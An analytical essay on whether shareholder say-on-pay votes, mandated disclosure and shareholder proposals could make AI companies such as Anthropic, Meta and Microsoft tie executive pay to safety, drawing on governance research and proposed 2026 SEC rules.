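Similar plans are not necessarily bad, and a two-year payoff for failure was probably a poor idea at most companies. But the pressure to conform matters for AI safety, because almost no company has a safety measure of the kind supporters propose. A board that introduced one would have to explain it to investors used to judging revenue, profit and share returns. Ferri and Göx conclude that investors have mostly used the votes to veto disputed terms or warn unresponsive boards, and have not produced new models of pay. If a major proxy adviser began to expect safety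 measures at AI companies, though, the same pressure could spread them within a few years.

### When disclosure alone can matter

Publishing information can change what companies do even if nobody's pay depends on it. The best evidence comes from another part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which made listed mine owners include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The government already published these records online, so investors could already look them up.

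In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. At the mines covered by the rule, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests the companies gave up some output to make the mines safer.

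The likely explanation is that many investors read financial reports but few search a regulator's database, and executives know it. The result supports one of the main arguments for safety-linked pay, that a published record gives outsiders something to hold a company to. It also suggests that a company might not need the bonus.

Say on pay has companies publish the board's own account of why executives deserved their pay, while the mining rule makes them publish safety records that include violations found by federal inspectors, whom the company does not choose or pay. Companies still report their own injury counts, but citations also fell, which makes it less likely that mines were simply recording fewer injuries.

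An AI company could use its annual report to disclose the number of serious incidents, the results of an outside review and the weaknesses it had not yet fixed. Shareholders could ask for this without deciding how much any of it should affect pay. As with a bonus tied to safety, someone outside the company would have to check that the disclosure was complete.

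## When a low vote changes what a board does

A board is most likely to act on a low vote when directors could lose their seats for ignoring it and shareholders have made clear what they want changed. Shareholders who want pay tied to safety could ask for it explicitly and vote against directors who ignore them. But shareholders rarely object to pay when the company is doing well, so a fast-growing AI company could win its pay vote easily whatever its safety record.

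### A threshold with a consequence

ISS reviews a board's response to a pay vote only if support was below 70%, though a company with 69% support has almost as many satisfied shareholders as one with 71%. Dey, Starkweather and White (2024), in *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement*, used this rule to test whether pressure from ISS changes how boards behave. Their 2022 draft compares 209 US companies with support just under 70% to 217 with support just over it, in votes from 2011 to 2019. The two groups were similar beforehand in size, pay and contact with investors, so later differences between them probably result from the review.

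A year after the vote, companies just below the threshold were about 17 percentage points more likely to report talks with shareholders. They had spoken to investors holding an extra 7% of their shares, and they reported 47% more shareholder concerns. They were still more likely to report such talks four years after the vote, even though ISS stops checking once it finds a company's response good enough.

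The 70% line seems to matter because ISS may oppose directors who respond poorly to a vote below it, and may oppose the whole board if this continues for several years. Dey and colleagues found the strongest reaction where directors were more likely to lose ISS's support. Narrowly missing 90% or 50% made no detectable difference, though companies on both sides of the 50% line were already under review. Glass Lewis, which had less than half of ISS's US market share in 2017, has its own threshold. Falling below it led to a smaller increase in talks, and that increase faded after a year.

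According to the draft, chief executives at companies with just under 70% support also received less in shares two years after the vote. The cut was in shares that vest with time, not in performance shares. The evidence that their total pay fell was weaker. Their companies also compared pay with fewer peers. The pay section of the proxy statement became more positive in tone, but it did not get longer or easier to read.

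A low vote over safety could set off the same review, but the board may be able to satisfy ISS by justifying a decision to change nothing.

Boards also react to opposition that triggers no formal review. According to research by Ertimur and colleagues that the draft cites, the chance that a company changed some element of pay in the first US season was 16% when opposition was below 20%, 36% when it was between 20% and 25%, and 72% when it was between 30% and 35%. Gregory-Smith, Thompson and Wright found a lower threshold in Britain, where they analysed 4,090 pay votes at large companies up to March 2012. They write on VoxEU that opposition of up to 10%, counting abstentions, did not restrain the next year's pay, but opposition above 10% did, especially for the highest-paid chief executives.

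### A threat to directors' seats

In Australia, low votes on pay can put directors' jobs at risk. Under the "two strikes" rule, in force since July 2011, a company receives a strike when at least 25% of votes go against its pay report. The next report must explain how the board proposes to address the objections, or why it proposes no action, according to the Parliament of Australia. If the company receives a second strike the following year, shareholders immediately vote on whether to "spill" the board. If a majority votes in favour, every director except the chief executive must stand for re-election within 90 days.

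The rule also bars the executives and directors named in the pay report from voting on it. This makes a strike more likely at companies where insiders own many shares.

An Australian company would have to hold a vote on spilling its board if 28% of votes went against its executive pay two years in a row. In the United States, a company with the same result would have enough support (72%) to avoid a review by ISS, but not by Glass Lewis.

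Grosse, Kean and Scott (2015) compared companies that received a strike in the rule's first two years (237 strikes in all) with companies of similar size in the same industries. After a strike, companies cut the chief executive's bonus by 57.1% more than the comparison companies did. The effect was small in dollars. At least half of the companies with a strike had paid no bonus before it, and the average bonus fell only from about A$94,500 to A$92,700. The researchers found no clear effect on total pay. Companies with a strike also lengthened their pay reports by about three-quarters of a page, or 11%, relative to the comparison group.

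A later study found a larger effect. *Lower Defeat Thresholds for Minority Shareholders and Corporate Governance* uses data on Australian companies from 2006 to 2014 to compare the effect of 25% to 50% opposition before and after the rule began in 2011. Before the rule, opposition at that level did not significantly reduce excess pay. Afterwards, it led companies to cut the chief executive's total pay by about a third on average.

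After the rule began, a strike also made independent directors 6.6 percentage points more likely to leave within a year. Chairs of pay committees who also sat on other boards lost 29% of those outside seats, compared with directors at companies without a strike. Chief executives were no more likely to lose their jobs. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, because companies that receive strikes may differ from others in ways they could not measure.

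Grosse and colleagues report that only three of the 223 companies that received strikes in 2011 and 2012 had their boards replaced. The threat could still have worked, because directors have reason to avoid even a small chance of losing their seats, and a strike can damage their reputations even without a spill.

The effect of strikes on Australian boards may be wearing off. In 2025, companies in the S&P/ASX 300 index received 33 strikes, down from 40 the year before, but nearly 40% of them were repeat strikes and average opposition reached 47%. Bielawska (2026), in *Looking at Shareholder Opposition to Executive Pay on Australia's S&P/ASX 300*, adds that companies with concentrated leadership are increasingly willing to accept repeated opposition. Support for the 20 spill resolutions put to a vote at companies in the index in 2025 stayed in the low single digits, according to Diligent. Support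 for a spill at BrainChip, which designs AI chips, was unusually high at 21% in May 2026. A board that has seen these results knows that investors who dislike its pay plan will probably still keep its directors.

Britain relies more on law. Shareholders there have a binding vote on future pay policy at least every three years, and must separately approve any payment outside it. If a policy required a pay cut after a safety failure, the committee could not simply ignore that requirement. But British policies often leave such cuts to the committee's judgement. Vodafone's 2014 policy, for example, gave its committee full discretion to reduce share awards that had not yet vested.

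The binding vote has not made investors look closely at such terms. Gerner-Beuerle and Kirchmaier (2016) examined the first binding votes at companies in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. Shareholders responded to the amount of pay, but how long executives had to wait for their shares and when the company could take pay back had no significant effect on their votes. Barry's model, in which shareholders hesitate to use a binding vote, is another reason not to expect much from one.

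In 2017, the Investment Association, a trade body for British fund managers, began publishing a register of listed companies where at least 20% of votes went against a resolution. Appearing on the register may embarrass a board, but it does not threaten any director's seat.

### A complaint the board can act on

Most companies that lose a say-on-pay vote win the next one, usually after changing their pay plans. Larcker, Song and Yu, in *Failed Say on Pay*, studied 77 US companies whose support fell below 50% in 2022. The companies gave these main reasons for losing:

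| Main complaint | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| A special award | 30% |
| Too few performance-based awards in the long-term plan | 18% |
| Pay too high overall | 13% |
| The measures used for the annual bonus | 12% |
| A bonus paid at directors' discretion | 10% |

The remaining complaints concerned the mix of pay, disclosure, the choice of peer companies and governance. Safety was not a category.

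The companies made an average of 2.5 changes each. Two-thirds altered the measures or weights in their incentive plans, the kind of change needed to tie pay to safety. About 36% disclosed more, 18% reduced overall pay and 16% added or strengthened a clawback. Average shareholder support recovered from 35% to 76%.

Median chief executive pay rose from $6.7 million to $16.8 million in the year that shareholders rejected, then fell to $10.4 million the next year. Much of the fall was in share awards. Special awards are one-offs, so some of that fall would probably have happened without the vote.

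Companies whose changes won ISS's approval almost always gained more support than those whose changes did not, however many changes they made. An unusual measure, such as a penalty for releasing a model before safety tests are complete, might therefore win back fewer votes than a standard remedy that ISS recognises.

Weaker evidence also points to the remedies. Fortune 1000 boards that had a poor vote in 2024 were generally able to fix the problem by the following season after talking to their large investors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Fortune 1000 Say-on-Pay* (2025). One-off awards were again among the complaints.

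Equilar's *The Effects of Say on Pay Failures* (2019) followed 49 companies that lost their shareholder votes on pay in 2018. Those that changed their performance measures or moved towards performance shares were the most likely to pass the next vote. The software company Qualys made seven changes, and its support rose from 38.8% to 97.3%. But three companies disclosed no changes in response to the vote, and all three passed the next year, one with 94%. Support tends to recover after an unusually bad result whatever the board does, so these recoveries make the remedies look more effective than they are.

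A pay cut without better results may not be enough to win back shareholders. After years of poor performance, the retailer Bed Bath & Beyond won only 43.9% support in a shareholder vote on executive pay. It cut its chief executive's target pay by 19%, but support fell to 21.4% at the next vote.

More disclosure was not enough either, and investors seem to want changes to the pay plan more than a better explanation of it. Equilar found that more disclosure was not very effective by itself, although few companies had tried it. Grosse and colleagues found that Australian companies that used more of their annual reports to explain pay were just as likely to receive a strike. In the study of the 70% threshold, companies under review did not write longer or clearer pay sections than companies that avoided review.

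The main difficulty for supporters of safety-linked pay is that other complaints may be easier to fix. Suppose 60% of votes support an AI company's pay plan, 28% oppose it because of a special award, and 12% oppose it because the bonus ignores safety. If the board wins back the 28% by promising never to repeat the award, support rises to 88% and the board can leave safety out of the bonus. The safety objectors would need more than 30% of the votes to keep support below ISS's threshold after the board fixes everything else.

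Investors would also have to tell the board what specific change they want. In a letter before the meeting, for example, they could ask it to make part of the chief executive's share award depend on completing the tests in the company's safety framework. If the board hears only that investors are "concerned about safety", it could add a page to the proxy statement and leave pay unchanged.

### Voters who look at more than returns

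Shareholders mostly object to pay when a company is performing badly. *Is Say on Pay All About Pay?* (Fisch, Palia and Davidoff Solomon, 2017) examined votes at S&P 1500 companies from 2010 to 2015. Excessive pay and a weak link between pay and performance both affected support, but poor company performance had a substantial effect of its own. When performance was good, shareholders hardly seemed to care about pay. ISS's recommendations also depended on performance, even after the researchers allowed for pay. In Britain, Gregory-Smith and colleagues found more support for pay at companies with better shareholder returns.

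Australian studies disagree about whether high pay or poor performance leads to strikes. Grosse and colleagues found no connection between strikes and any measure of the chief executive's pay. Strikes were more common at companies with heavy debts and a low market value relative to their assets, which suggests that shareholders were punishing years of poor performance. *Lower Defeat Thresholds* reports that excess pay made a strike more likely and poor performance did not. It covers more years and allows for lasting differences between companies, so it is probably the better guide to Australia. Investors there may judge pay separately from returns more often than American investors do.

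Clearer information can change how shareholders vote. In 2022, the SEC adopted a rule that requires companies to publish one table showing the chief executive's reported pay and "compensation actually paid" (which includes later changes in share values) alongside the shareholder returns of the company and its peers. Investors could already find or calculate most of these figures, so the rule mainly made them easier to use.

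Dey, Sensoy and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Versus Performance and Investor Voting Decisions*, collected the first tables from more than 2,500 companies. Support for the pay resolution changed more from the year before when the two pay figures were further apart. Support for directors on the compensation committee changed too, but support for other directors did not. The researchers also checked figures for the previous year, which companies had not published when shareholders voted on that year's pay. Those figures were unrelated to the earlier votes, so investors were probably reacting to the new table.

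A high figure for compensation actually paid, relative to reported pay, reduced support when shareholders had lost money and increased it when they had made money. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, also responded differently depending on performance. The study covers only the first year of the rule and cannot show whether shareholders' voting decisions improved.

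An AI company might release a model before its safety team has finished testing it. If the model sold well and the share price doubled, the chief executive's unvested shares would also rise in value, and investors would be more inclined to approve the chief executive's pay. If the model later caused serious harm and the shares collapsed, the same investors might vote against the pay, but too late to influence the release.

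A low vote could make matters worse. Fisch and colleagues warn that if shareholders use the vote to punish poor short-term returns, directors and executives may focus more on the share price. A leader who expected a safety delay to lower the price would then have another reason to avoid the delay.

Investors responded to a number that the SEC's new table placed beside returns, just as British investors responded to headline pay figures and passed over the detailed terms. This offers some hope that a safety result in a standard table, such as the number of serious incidents that an outside evaluator confirmed, might influence votes more than several pages about a company's commitment to safety. Investors would still weigh that result against the returns in the next column.

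### Advisers and funds willing to object

ISS's opposition can often produce a low vote on its own, but it usually isn't enough to defeat a resolution. Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, compared companies on either side of a cutoff in ISS's guidelines and found that a negative recommendation reduced support for pay by about 25 percentage points in 2010 and 2011. A drop of that size would take a company from the average 91% support to 66%, which is low enough for a review but far from a defeat. Some researchers think ISS's influence has declined since then.

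Companies nonetheless rarely lose a pay vote unless ISS opposes the resolution. ISS had opposed all but one of the companies that lost in 2022 and for which Larcker and colleagues report its recommendation. Yet according to Fisch and colleagues, ISS opposed 10% to 12% of pay resolutions at Russell 3000 companies each year, while fewer than 3% lost, which shows that many large investors make up their own minds.

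Most of this evidence comes from years when ISS and Glass Lewis each had one widely followed policy and large funds could tell boards fairly freely what they wanted. Both conditions are weakening. A fund can still vote against an AI company's executive pay because the bonus isn't tied to safety. But the SEC's February 2025 guidance gives it more reason to hesitate before telling the board that its support depends on adding a safety measure, because that could look like an attempt to influence control of the company.

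A safety complaint can also be overlooked more easily now that ISS accepts changes from boards that tried and failed to learn why shareholders objected. Such a board would have to guess the reason and would probably choose remedies that have worked elsewhere, such as dropping a special award or adding performance shares.

If one of the four research perspectives Glass Lewis plans to offer included safety, it would reach only the clients who chose it. Spreading clients across several policies would also make it harder for any single recommendation to push support for a company's pay below a threshold.

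If fewer investors followed ISS, its threshold would lose much of its force, and the large index funds are unlikely to replace it automatically. The 70% study found nothing in the published policies of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street that required companies to talk to shareholders after a particular level of opposition.

Some advisers object more often. Egan-Jones' *Do shareholders have a say on say-on-pay?* reports that the firm opposed pay at more than 30% of S&P 500 companies in 2024 under its two most popular policies. But the firm, which is much smaller than ISS, designs those policies to protect shareholders' wealth and thinks chief executives who produce above-average returns deserve to be well paid. It might not object to pay at a careless AI company whose shares had soared. Safety campaigners need advisers and funds that will oppose pay at a successful company because of the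 risks it takes. Those are much rarer than advisers and funds that are strict about pay.

### A checklist for any company

The more of these questions a reader can answer with yes, the more likely a low vote is to change what executives are paid for:

- Could the objectors win enough votes to trigger a consequence? In the United States that means more than 30% of votes cast, and in Australia at least 25%.
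- Would they still have enough votes if the board fixed every other complaint about pay?
- Could directors who ignored the vote lose their seats, or does a founder or other large holder have enough votes to protect them?
- Have the objectors told the board, before the vote, which change they want?
- Can the compensation committee make that change within a year, without breaking existing contracts?
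- Would ISS or the company's largest investors accept the change as a good response?
- Have returns been poor or, if they have been good, have large investors said that they will oppose the pay anyway?
- Does the company publish a safety result that investors can compare with earlier years and that someone outside the company has checked?

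## Whether shareholders in AI companies can use these votes

Outside shareholders have a realistic chance of changing executives' pay at Microsoft and Amazon, where nobody holds a majority of the votes. Founders can outvote everyone else at Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and OpenAI has no public shareholders. The SEC has proposed three changes that would further weaken outside shareholders. One of them could free Anthropic from say-on-pay votes until 2032. Stronger shareholder votes would not necessarily make AI safer, because investors may want a company to move faster than its founders want.

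### Who holds the votes

| Company | Who can decide a general shareholder vote | Say on pay |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Many holders, none with a majority | Every year |
| Amazon | Many holders, none with a majority | Every year |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly more than half the votes | Every three years |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | Every three years, next due in 2028 |
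| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Newly listed |
| Anthropic | Its seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the votes | First vote due in 2027 under existing rules |
| OpenAI | No public shareholders | None |

Amazon has dispersed owners, and their votes on pay have not secured the performance conditions that some of them wanted. In 2021, the company gave its new chief executive, Andrew Jassy, shares worth about $212 million that vest over roughly ten years. Only 56% of votes supported the pay resolution in 2022, far below the threshold under which ISS reviews a board's response. Support rose to 68% in 2023, which was still low. Amazon has not given Jassy another award of that size, but it has continued to pay executives mainly in shares that vest with time alone.

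The three largest index fund managers together hold roughly a fifth of Microsoft's shares. If all three opposed the pay resolution because security counts for too little of Satya Nadella's bonus, other investors would need to add about 10 percentage points of opposition to produce a low vote. That is difficult but possible, and no founder could block it.

A say-on-pay vote every three years is much less useful than an annual one. In 2026, a year after its last say-on-pay vote, Meta disclosed a plan to reward executives if its market value reaches $9 trillion. Unless Meta holds a vote early, its shareholders will have no say-on-pay vote on the plan until 2028.

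In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors and could ask them to tie executives' pay to safety, but investors who buy shares on the stock market have no part in the decision.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders control the company through a single "Class F" share, which belongs to Founder LLC, an entity whose members are the co-founders. The share has no claim on profits. Its number of votes adjusts so that it always has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders as a whole, Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. If the company sells more "Class A" shares to the public, the founders' percentage of the votes stays the same. Their control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Dario Amodei owns only about 2%,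 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

Each of the seven founders has one vote within Founder LLC, so any four can decide how the Class F share votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, if one founder left, the other six could split three to three. If 60% of Class A votes then went against the executives' pay, 60% of the Class F votes would too, and the resolution would fail.

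The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus did not include a founder share, but a later draft added one with no fixed expiry date, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). It can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, but a further 450 days must pass before the company buys back the share for nothing.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust does not vote on pay or on shareholder proposals. The founders' 50.1% applies to both, and to elections for the remaining board seats, according to Reuters reporting carried by KSL. Outside shareholders therefore cannot remove directors who ignore a low vote.

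They would also struggle to produce a low vote in the first place. The prospectus lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven founders, including some options and unvested stock. If Amodei's 245 million shares are about 2% of the company, the seven together have roughly 14%. Some other shares, mostly held by strategic partners, do not ordinarily vote, so the founders' part of the Class A votes is probably a little higher. Suppose it is 15%, and that everyone votes:

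Founders: 50.1% + (0.15 × 49.9%) = 57.6% of all votes

Everyone else: 0.85 × 49.9% = 42.4% of all votes

Opposition needed for a low vote: 30% ÷ 42.4% = 71% of everyone else's votes

If a fifth of the outside shares did not vote, the founders' votes would count for even more, and defeating the resolution would take 81% of the outside votes cast. Opposition of 71% would be a heavy defeat at a company with dispersed owners, but at Anthropic the published result would be about 70% support.

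Two of the seven founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are also executives whose pay shareholders would vote on. US law, unlike Australia's two-strikes rule, does not stop the Amodeis from voting on it.

Someone who wanted Anthropic to tie pay to safety would do better to approach its directors or the trust. The compensation committee's members are all independent directors. Its chair, Vas Narasimhan, also sits on the board's safety and risk committee, so he is well placed to connect pay with safety. The trust could replace directors who showed no interest. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks more like a good corporate governance body than one focused on AI safety. He adds that the founders and employees can together overrule it.

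### Proposals at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Shareholder proposals can ask for safety-linked pay directly, but such proposals have a poor record at AI companies. In 2019 and 2020, Alphabet's shareholders rejected proposals asking the company to study whether senior executives' pay should depend partly on sustainability measures. A 2023 proposal at Microsoft, which did not mention pay, asked for a report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI and won about 21% of the vote. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so the proposal failed because most of its investors did not support it.

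At a controlled company, the total can hide much stronger support. A 2023 proposal asked Meta to set targets for reducing harm to children and report on its progress. It won about 16% of the vote. If Zuckerberg held 61% of the votes and opposed it, and everyone voted, the support among other shareholders was:

16% ÷ 39% = 41%

The true figure was higher because many outside shareholders did not vote, and the proposal's backers put it at slightly more than half. A result like that would put the board under heavy pressure at a company with one vote per share, but Meta's board answers to a shareholder who opposed the proposal.

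Proposals on children's safety kept failing at Meta for years. Zuckerberg could defeat them alone, including the 2026 proposal on tying executives' pay to child safety.

Meta agreed to a settlement in August 2026, after the shareholder proposals, but the timing does not show that they contributed to it. Zuckerberg could outvote the other shareholders and defeat the proposals. They may still have helped by keeping the subject in front of investors and journalists, and the campaign's supporters could cite Meta's rejections as evidence that it had been warned. But the New Mexico court had penalized Meta five months earlier, and that kind of liability gives a company a reason to settle whether or not its shareholders complain.

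Zuckerberg's control of Meta may soon depend even less on his financial stake. In October 2026, Meta announced that it would give shareholders one new nonvoting share for each share they hold, effective January 19, 2027. He could then sell the new shares without losing any votes. A shareholder has challenged the plan in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Legal 500 expects Meta to do better there than Cloudflare, an internet company, because Meta's charter already gives Zuckerberg his votes, whereas Cloudflare's founders tried to increase their control seven years after it went public.

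### The May plan: five years without a vote

The SEC's May 2026 proposal would exempt most listed companies from say on pay. *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, by Perry, Walsh and Zepralka, describes the two main groups of companies it would create. "Large accelerated filers" would keep the full set of duties, but a company would join this group only if outside investors held at least $2 billion of its shares for two years running and it had been filing public reports for at least 60 consecutive months. Every other company would be a "non-accelerated filer" and would not have to hold advisory votes on pay, on how often to vote on pay, or on golden parachutes.

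A&O Shearman emphasises that the 60-month period would apply to every newly public company, however large. A company can currently become a large accelerated filer after 12 months.

Under the existing rules, Anthropic cannot use the exemption for emerging growth companies, because its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion was far above the $1.235 billion limit. It should therefore hold its first say-on-pay vote at its first annual meeting as a listed company, probably in 2027.

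The May plan would change that. Anthropic listed in November 2026 and would complete 60 months of reporting in late 2031. Companies determine their status on the last day of their financial year, so Anthropic could first become a large accelerated filer on December 31, 2031. Its first compulsory vote under the new rules would come in 2032 at the earliest.

The transition terms don't change this. Companies that are already public would determine their status as of the end of the financial year before the final rules take effect. If the rules take effect in 2027, that date is December 31, 2026, when Anthropic will have been public for about six weeks, too short a time to count as a large accelerated filer under either the old test or the new one. Anthropic could skip even its first vote if the rules take effect before its 2027 meeting. If they take effect later, shareholders might vote in 2027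 and not again until 2032.

Anthropic could still choose to hold votes. SpaceX, which also went public recently, would not have to hold them in its first five years as a public company either, and neither would OpenAI if it listed. The plan would not affect Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet or Meta, which have all been public for much longer than five years.

The SEC argues that lighter duties would encourage more companies to go public and stay public, so investors would learn more about them than they could if the companies were private. It also notes that Congress already gives emerging growth companies a similar five-year period, which it says "generally has not resulted in investor protection concerns". By the SEC's figures, about 19.2% of companies would be large accelerated filers under the plan, compared with 20.7% without the 60-month condition. Based on its other counts, the difference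 is roughly 90 companies.

But those 90 include some of the most valuable companies in the world. The SEC sets the threshold by size because it believes large companies can afford more disclosure and attract more market attention. That reasoning suggests Anthropic, whose listing alone was about 40 times the $2 billion threshold, should have full duties from the start. Emerging growth companies are an imperfect precedent because they lose their status early if they grow too large.

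Perry and colleagues suggest that, without a vote on pay, investors might express their views by talking to companies more, putting forward more proposals, or voting against the chairs and members of compensation committees. At Anthropic, the founders and the trust could defeat both the proposals and the votes against committee members. The SEC's next plan would also make it harder to put forward proposals at any company.

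### The September plan: an end to the federal right to make proposals

On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which lets shareholders put proposals on company ballots. Its main reason is that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency and intrudes on state law (SEC press release, 2026). National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8* adds that the agency does not think the rule's long history makes up for a lack of legal authority.

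The SEC also makes the practical argument that responding to proposals costs companies money and most proposals fail. It infers from the failures that the people who file proposals often pursue aims that other shareholders don't share. That inference is weak at a company like Meta, where a proposal can fail even if most shareholders other than the founder support it.

Critics argue that companies and investors have long relied on the rule. As You Sow, which files proposals on behalf of shareholders, condemned the plan before its publication, saying it would end 83 years of federal enforcement of a basic shareholder right (As You Sow, 2026). In a petition reported by ESG Dive, investors called proposals one of the few ways scattered shareholders can hold managers to account. They asked the SEC to consider keeping the rule but ending its staff's role in deciding which proposals a company may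 leave out.

The SEC has already largely given up that role. In November 2025, it stopped ruling on most companies' requests to omit proposals. It now sends a letter of no objection if the company states that it has a valid reason. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) reports that shareholders submitted 627 proposals for the 2026 season, 19% fewer than in 2025. Proposals on social issues fell by about a third, from 209 to 141, while proposals on corporate governance rose by about 21%. The law firm thinks shareholders may have moved towards subjects that companies could not easily exclude. Six disputes over excluded proposals went to court, an unusually high number.

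A proposal to tie pay to AI safety could count as a governance proposal or a social one, since pay is a governance subject and safety is often treated as a social one. If social proposals remain easier to exclude, campaigners have a reason to focus their proposals on how the committee designs pay and say less about the wider dangers of AI.

A&O Shearman does not expect the plan to affect the 2027 season and thinks opponents will probably sue if the SEC adopts it. That delay matters little for Anthropic's newest shareholders. Rule 14a-8 requires a shareholder to have held at least $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Someone who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading could not qualify until November 19, 2027, so their first chance would be the 2028 meeting, and the rule may no longer exist by then.

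Even under the existing rule, Anthropic could eventually exclude proposals on an unpopular subject. A company may omit a proposal if shareholders have voted on substantially the same subject at least three times in the past five years and the latest proposal won less than 25% support. If the founders voted no, a proposal would need 59% of the other shareholders' votes to reach 25%.

Without the rule, Delaware law and Anthropic's charter and bylaws would determine whether a shareholder could put a proposal on the company's ballot. Companies could choose to keep a system like the current one, but the founders' votes would make it hard for outsiders to force Anthropic to. SpaceX is a Texas company, and a 2025 Texas law allows some listed companies to accept proposals only from shareholders with at least $1 million in shares or 3% of the votes.

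A smaller part of the September plan could also hurt a safety campaign. Shareholders can now file a public notice with the SEC urging others to vote a certain way, even without asking for their proxies. The SEC would abolish these notices. Investors could still publish their views elsewhere, but they would lose a standard place to explain that a vote against pay was meant to promote safety.

The other change concerns proposals that a shareholder presents at the meeting but that are not on the company's ballot. Shareholders who return the company's proxy card authorise the company to vote their shares. The SEC would let the company use that authority to vote against such a proposal if it briefly described the proposal and said how it would vote. Shareholders could tick a box to prevent this, but those who overlooked the box would in effect be voting with management.

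### The November plan: two executives instead of five

In November 2026, the SEC proposed requiring companies to disclose the pay of only their chief executive and chief financial officer, instead of at least five executives. At Anthropic, these are Dario Amodei and Krishna Rao. Daniela Amodei, the president, received nearly as much as her brother for 2025 and almost 23 times as much as Rao, but the proposal could remove her pay from both the annual disclosure and the say-on-pay vote.

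Morrison Foerster expects that investors and proxy advisers may ask companies to keep disclosing the pay of a highly paid president or a likely successor. Companies could do so voluntarily, but they would have to complete all three new pay tables for that person, so they could not publish only the flattering figures.

The SEC reasons that chief executives and finance chiefs manage a company's most important matters, so information about their pay is generally the most useful to investors. This reasoning fits an AI company less well, because a president, a chief scientist or a head of research may make its most important safety decisions. A board that tied those people's pay to safety would not have to disclose it.

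The plan would also end the requirement that companies describe how they pay employees in general if that pay creates risks reasonably likely to do the company serious harm. This requirement is unusually relevant to AI, since a company that gave its AI researchers large bonuses for meeting release dates might currently have to discuss them.

The plan could also remove security costs from reported pay. Companies must now report many personal benefits if they total more than $10,000, and the plan would raise that threshold to $150,000. It would also let a company leave out round-the-clock security that it reasonably considers part of an executive's job, according to the National Law Review. This could lower Dario Amodei's reported pay, but it would have little effect on incentives, because nobody has suggested tying executives' security to safety results.

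The proposal includes a new table that could help safety campaigners. It would track each share award until it vested, expired or was exercised. Investors told the SEC that they find it hard to follow an award from grant to final payout. If Anthropic attached a safety condition to an award and cancelled the award after a failure, the table would make the result easier to see than it is now.

Under the plan, the main explanation of pay covers only three subjects: what the pay is meant to achieve, how the company decides the important parts of it, and how it considered the last say-on-pay vote. A large safety condition would normally belong there, but a company might decide a small one is not important enough to mention.

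If the SEC adopts the May plan as well, Anthropic would not have to write that explanation during its first five years, as the National Law Review explains. Its shareholders would receive tables for two executives, with any notes needed to understand them, and would have no vote.

According to Morrison Foerster, if the SEC adopts the November plan in 2027, companies whose financial year is the calendar year could use the new rules in their 2028 proxy statements and would have to use them in 2029. As of early December 2026, all three plans are still proposals. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, strongly supports them, but two new nominees to the commission could affect the final rules.

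### Whether investors would vote for safety

Some people would welcome weaker shareholder votes at AI companies because they fear that investors would use stronger ones to demand faster releases. In the earlier example, shareholders expected to gain $8 billion from a release that would cost society $32 billion. Shareholders with real power over pay might reject a safety condition because it made such a release less likely. They might also vote against a founder's pay if a delay lost the company customers.

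Anthropic makes a version of this argument for its own structure. In its prospectus, it describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns that the structure will limit outside investors' influence, and that the founders' and the trust's interests may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

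But founder control protects whatever the founders want, which may not be safety. Zuckerberg's votes defeated shareholders who asked for more attention to children's safety. Musk's control of SpaceX protects an award that depends on market value and goals for Mars. At Anthropic, the evidence is mixed. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to fall behind its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. He thinks the document understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay, which outside shareholders could not have forced or prevented.

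Giving control to guardians of a mission has its own risks. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, it left an independent board in charge of the company's social mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, conclude that these guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they intended. They think this danger can explain why Anthropic gave a large majority of its investors a "kill switch" to remove its trust.

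OpenAI is the other well-known case. Its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but staff and investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. Former directors have since testified that he misled them, according to Fortune (2026). The board acted over its trust in Altman and not over a particular model, so this was not a clean test of safety against profit. It does show that investors and employees with money at stake can defeat a board without a shareholder vote, so taking votes away from investors does not remove their influence.

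Investors also do not all have the same interests. A large index fund owns a small part of nearly every listed company, so it would bear some of the harm that an AI disaster did to other businesses. Take a fund with 1% of the AI company in the example and 1% of every other listed company. If more than $80 billion of the $400 billion of outside harm fell on those other companies, the fund would expect to lose from the release:

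0.9 × $20 billion − 0.1 × ($100 billion + $80 billion) = 0

Such a fund has a financial reason to vote for caution, even though a shareholder who owned only the AI company would vote for speed. That reason would weaken if other companies in the fund expected to profit from using the new model. Fund managers also compete on cost and have little reason to pay for research into AI safety. Few funds have acted on their financial interest in caution.

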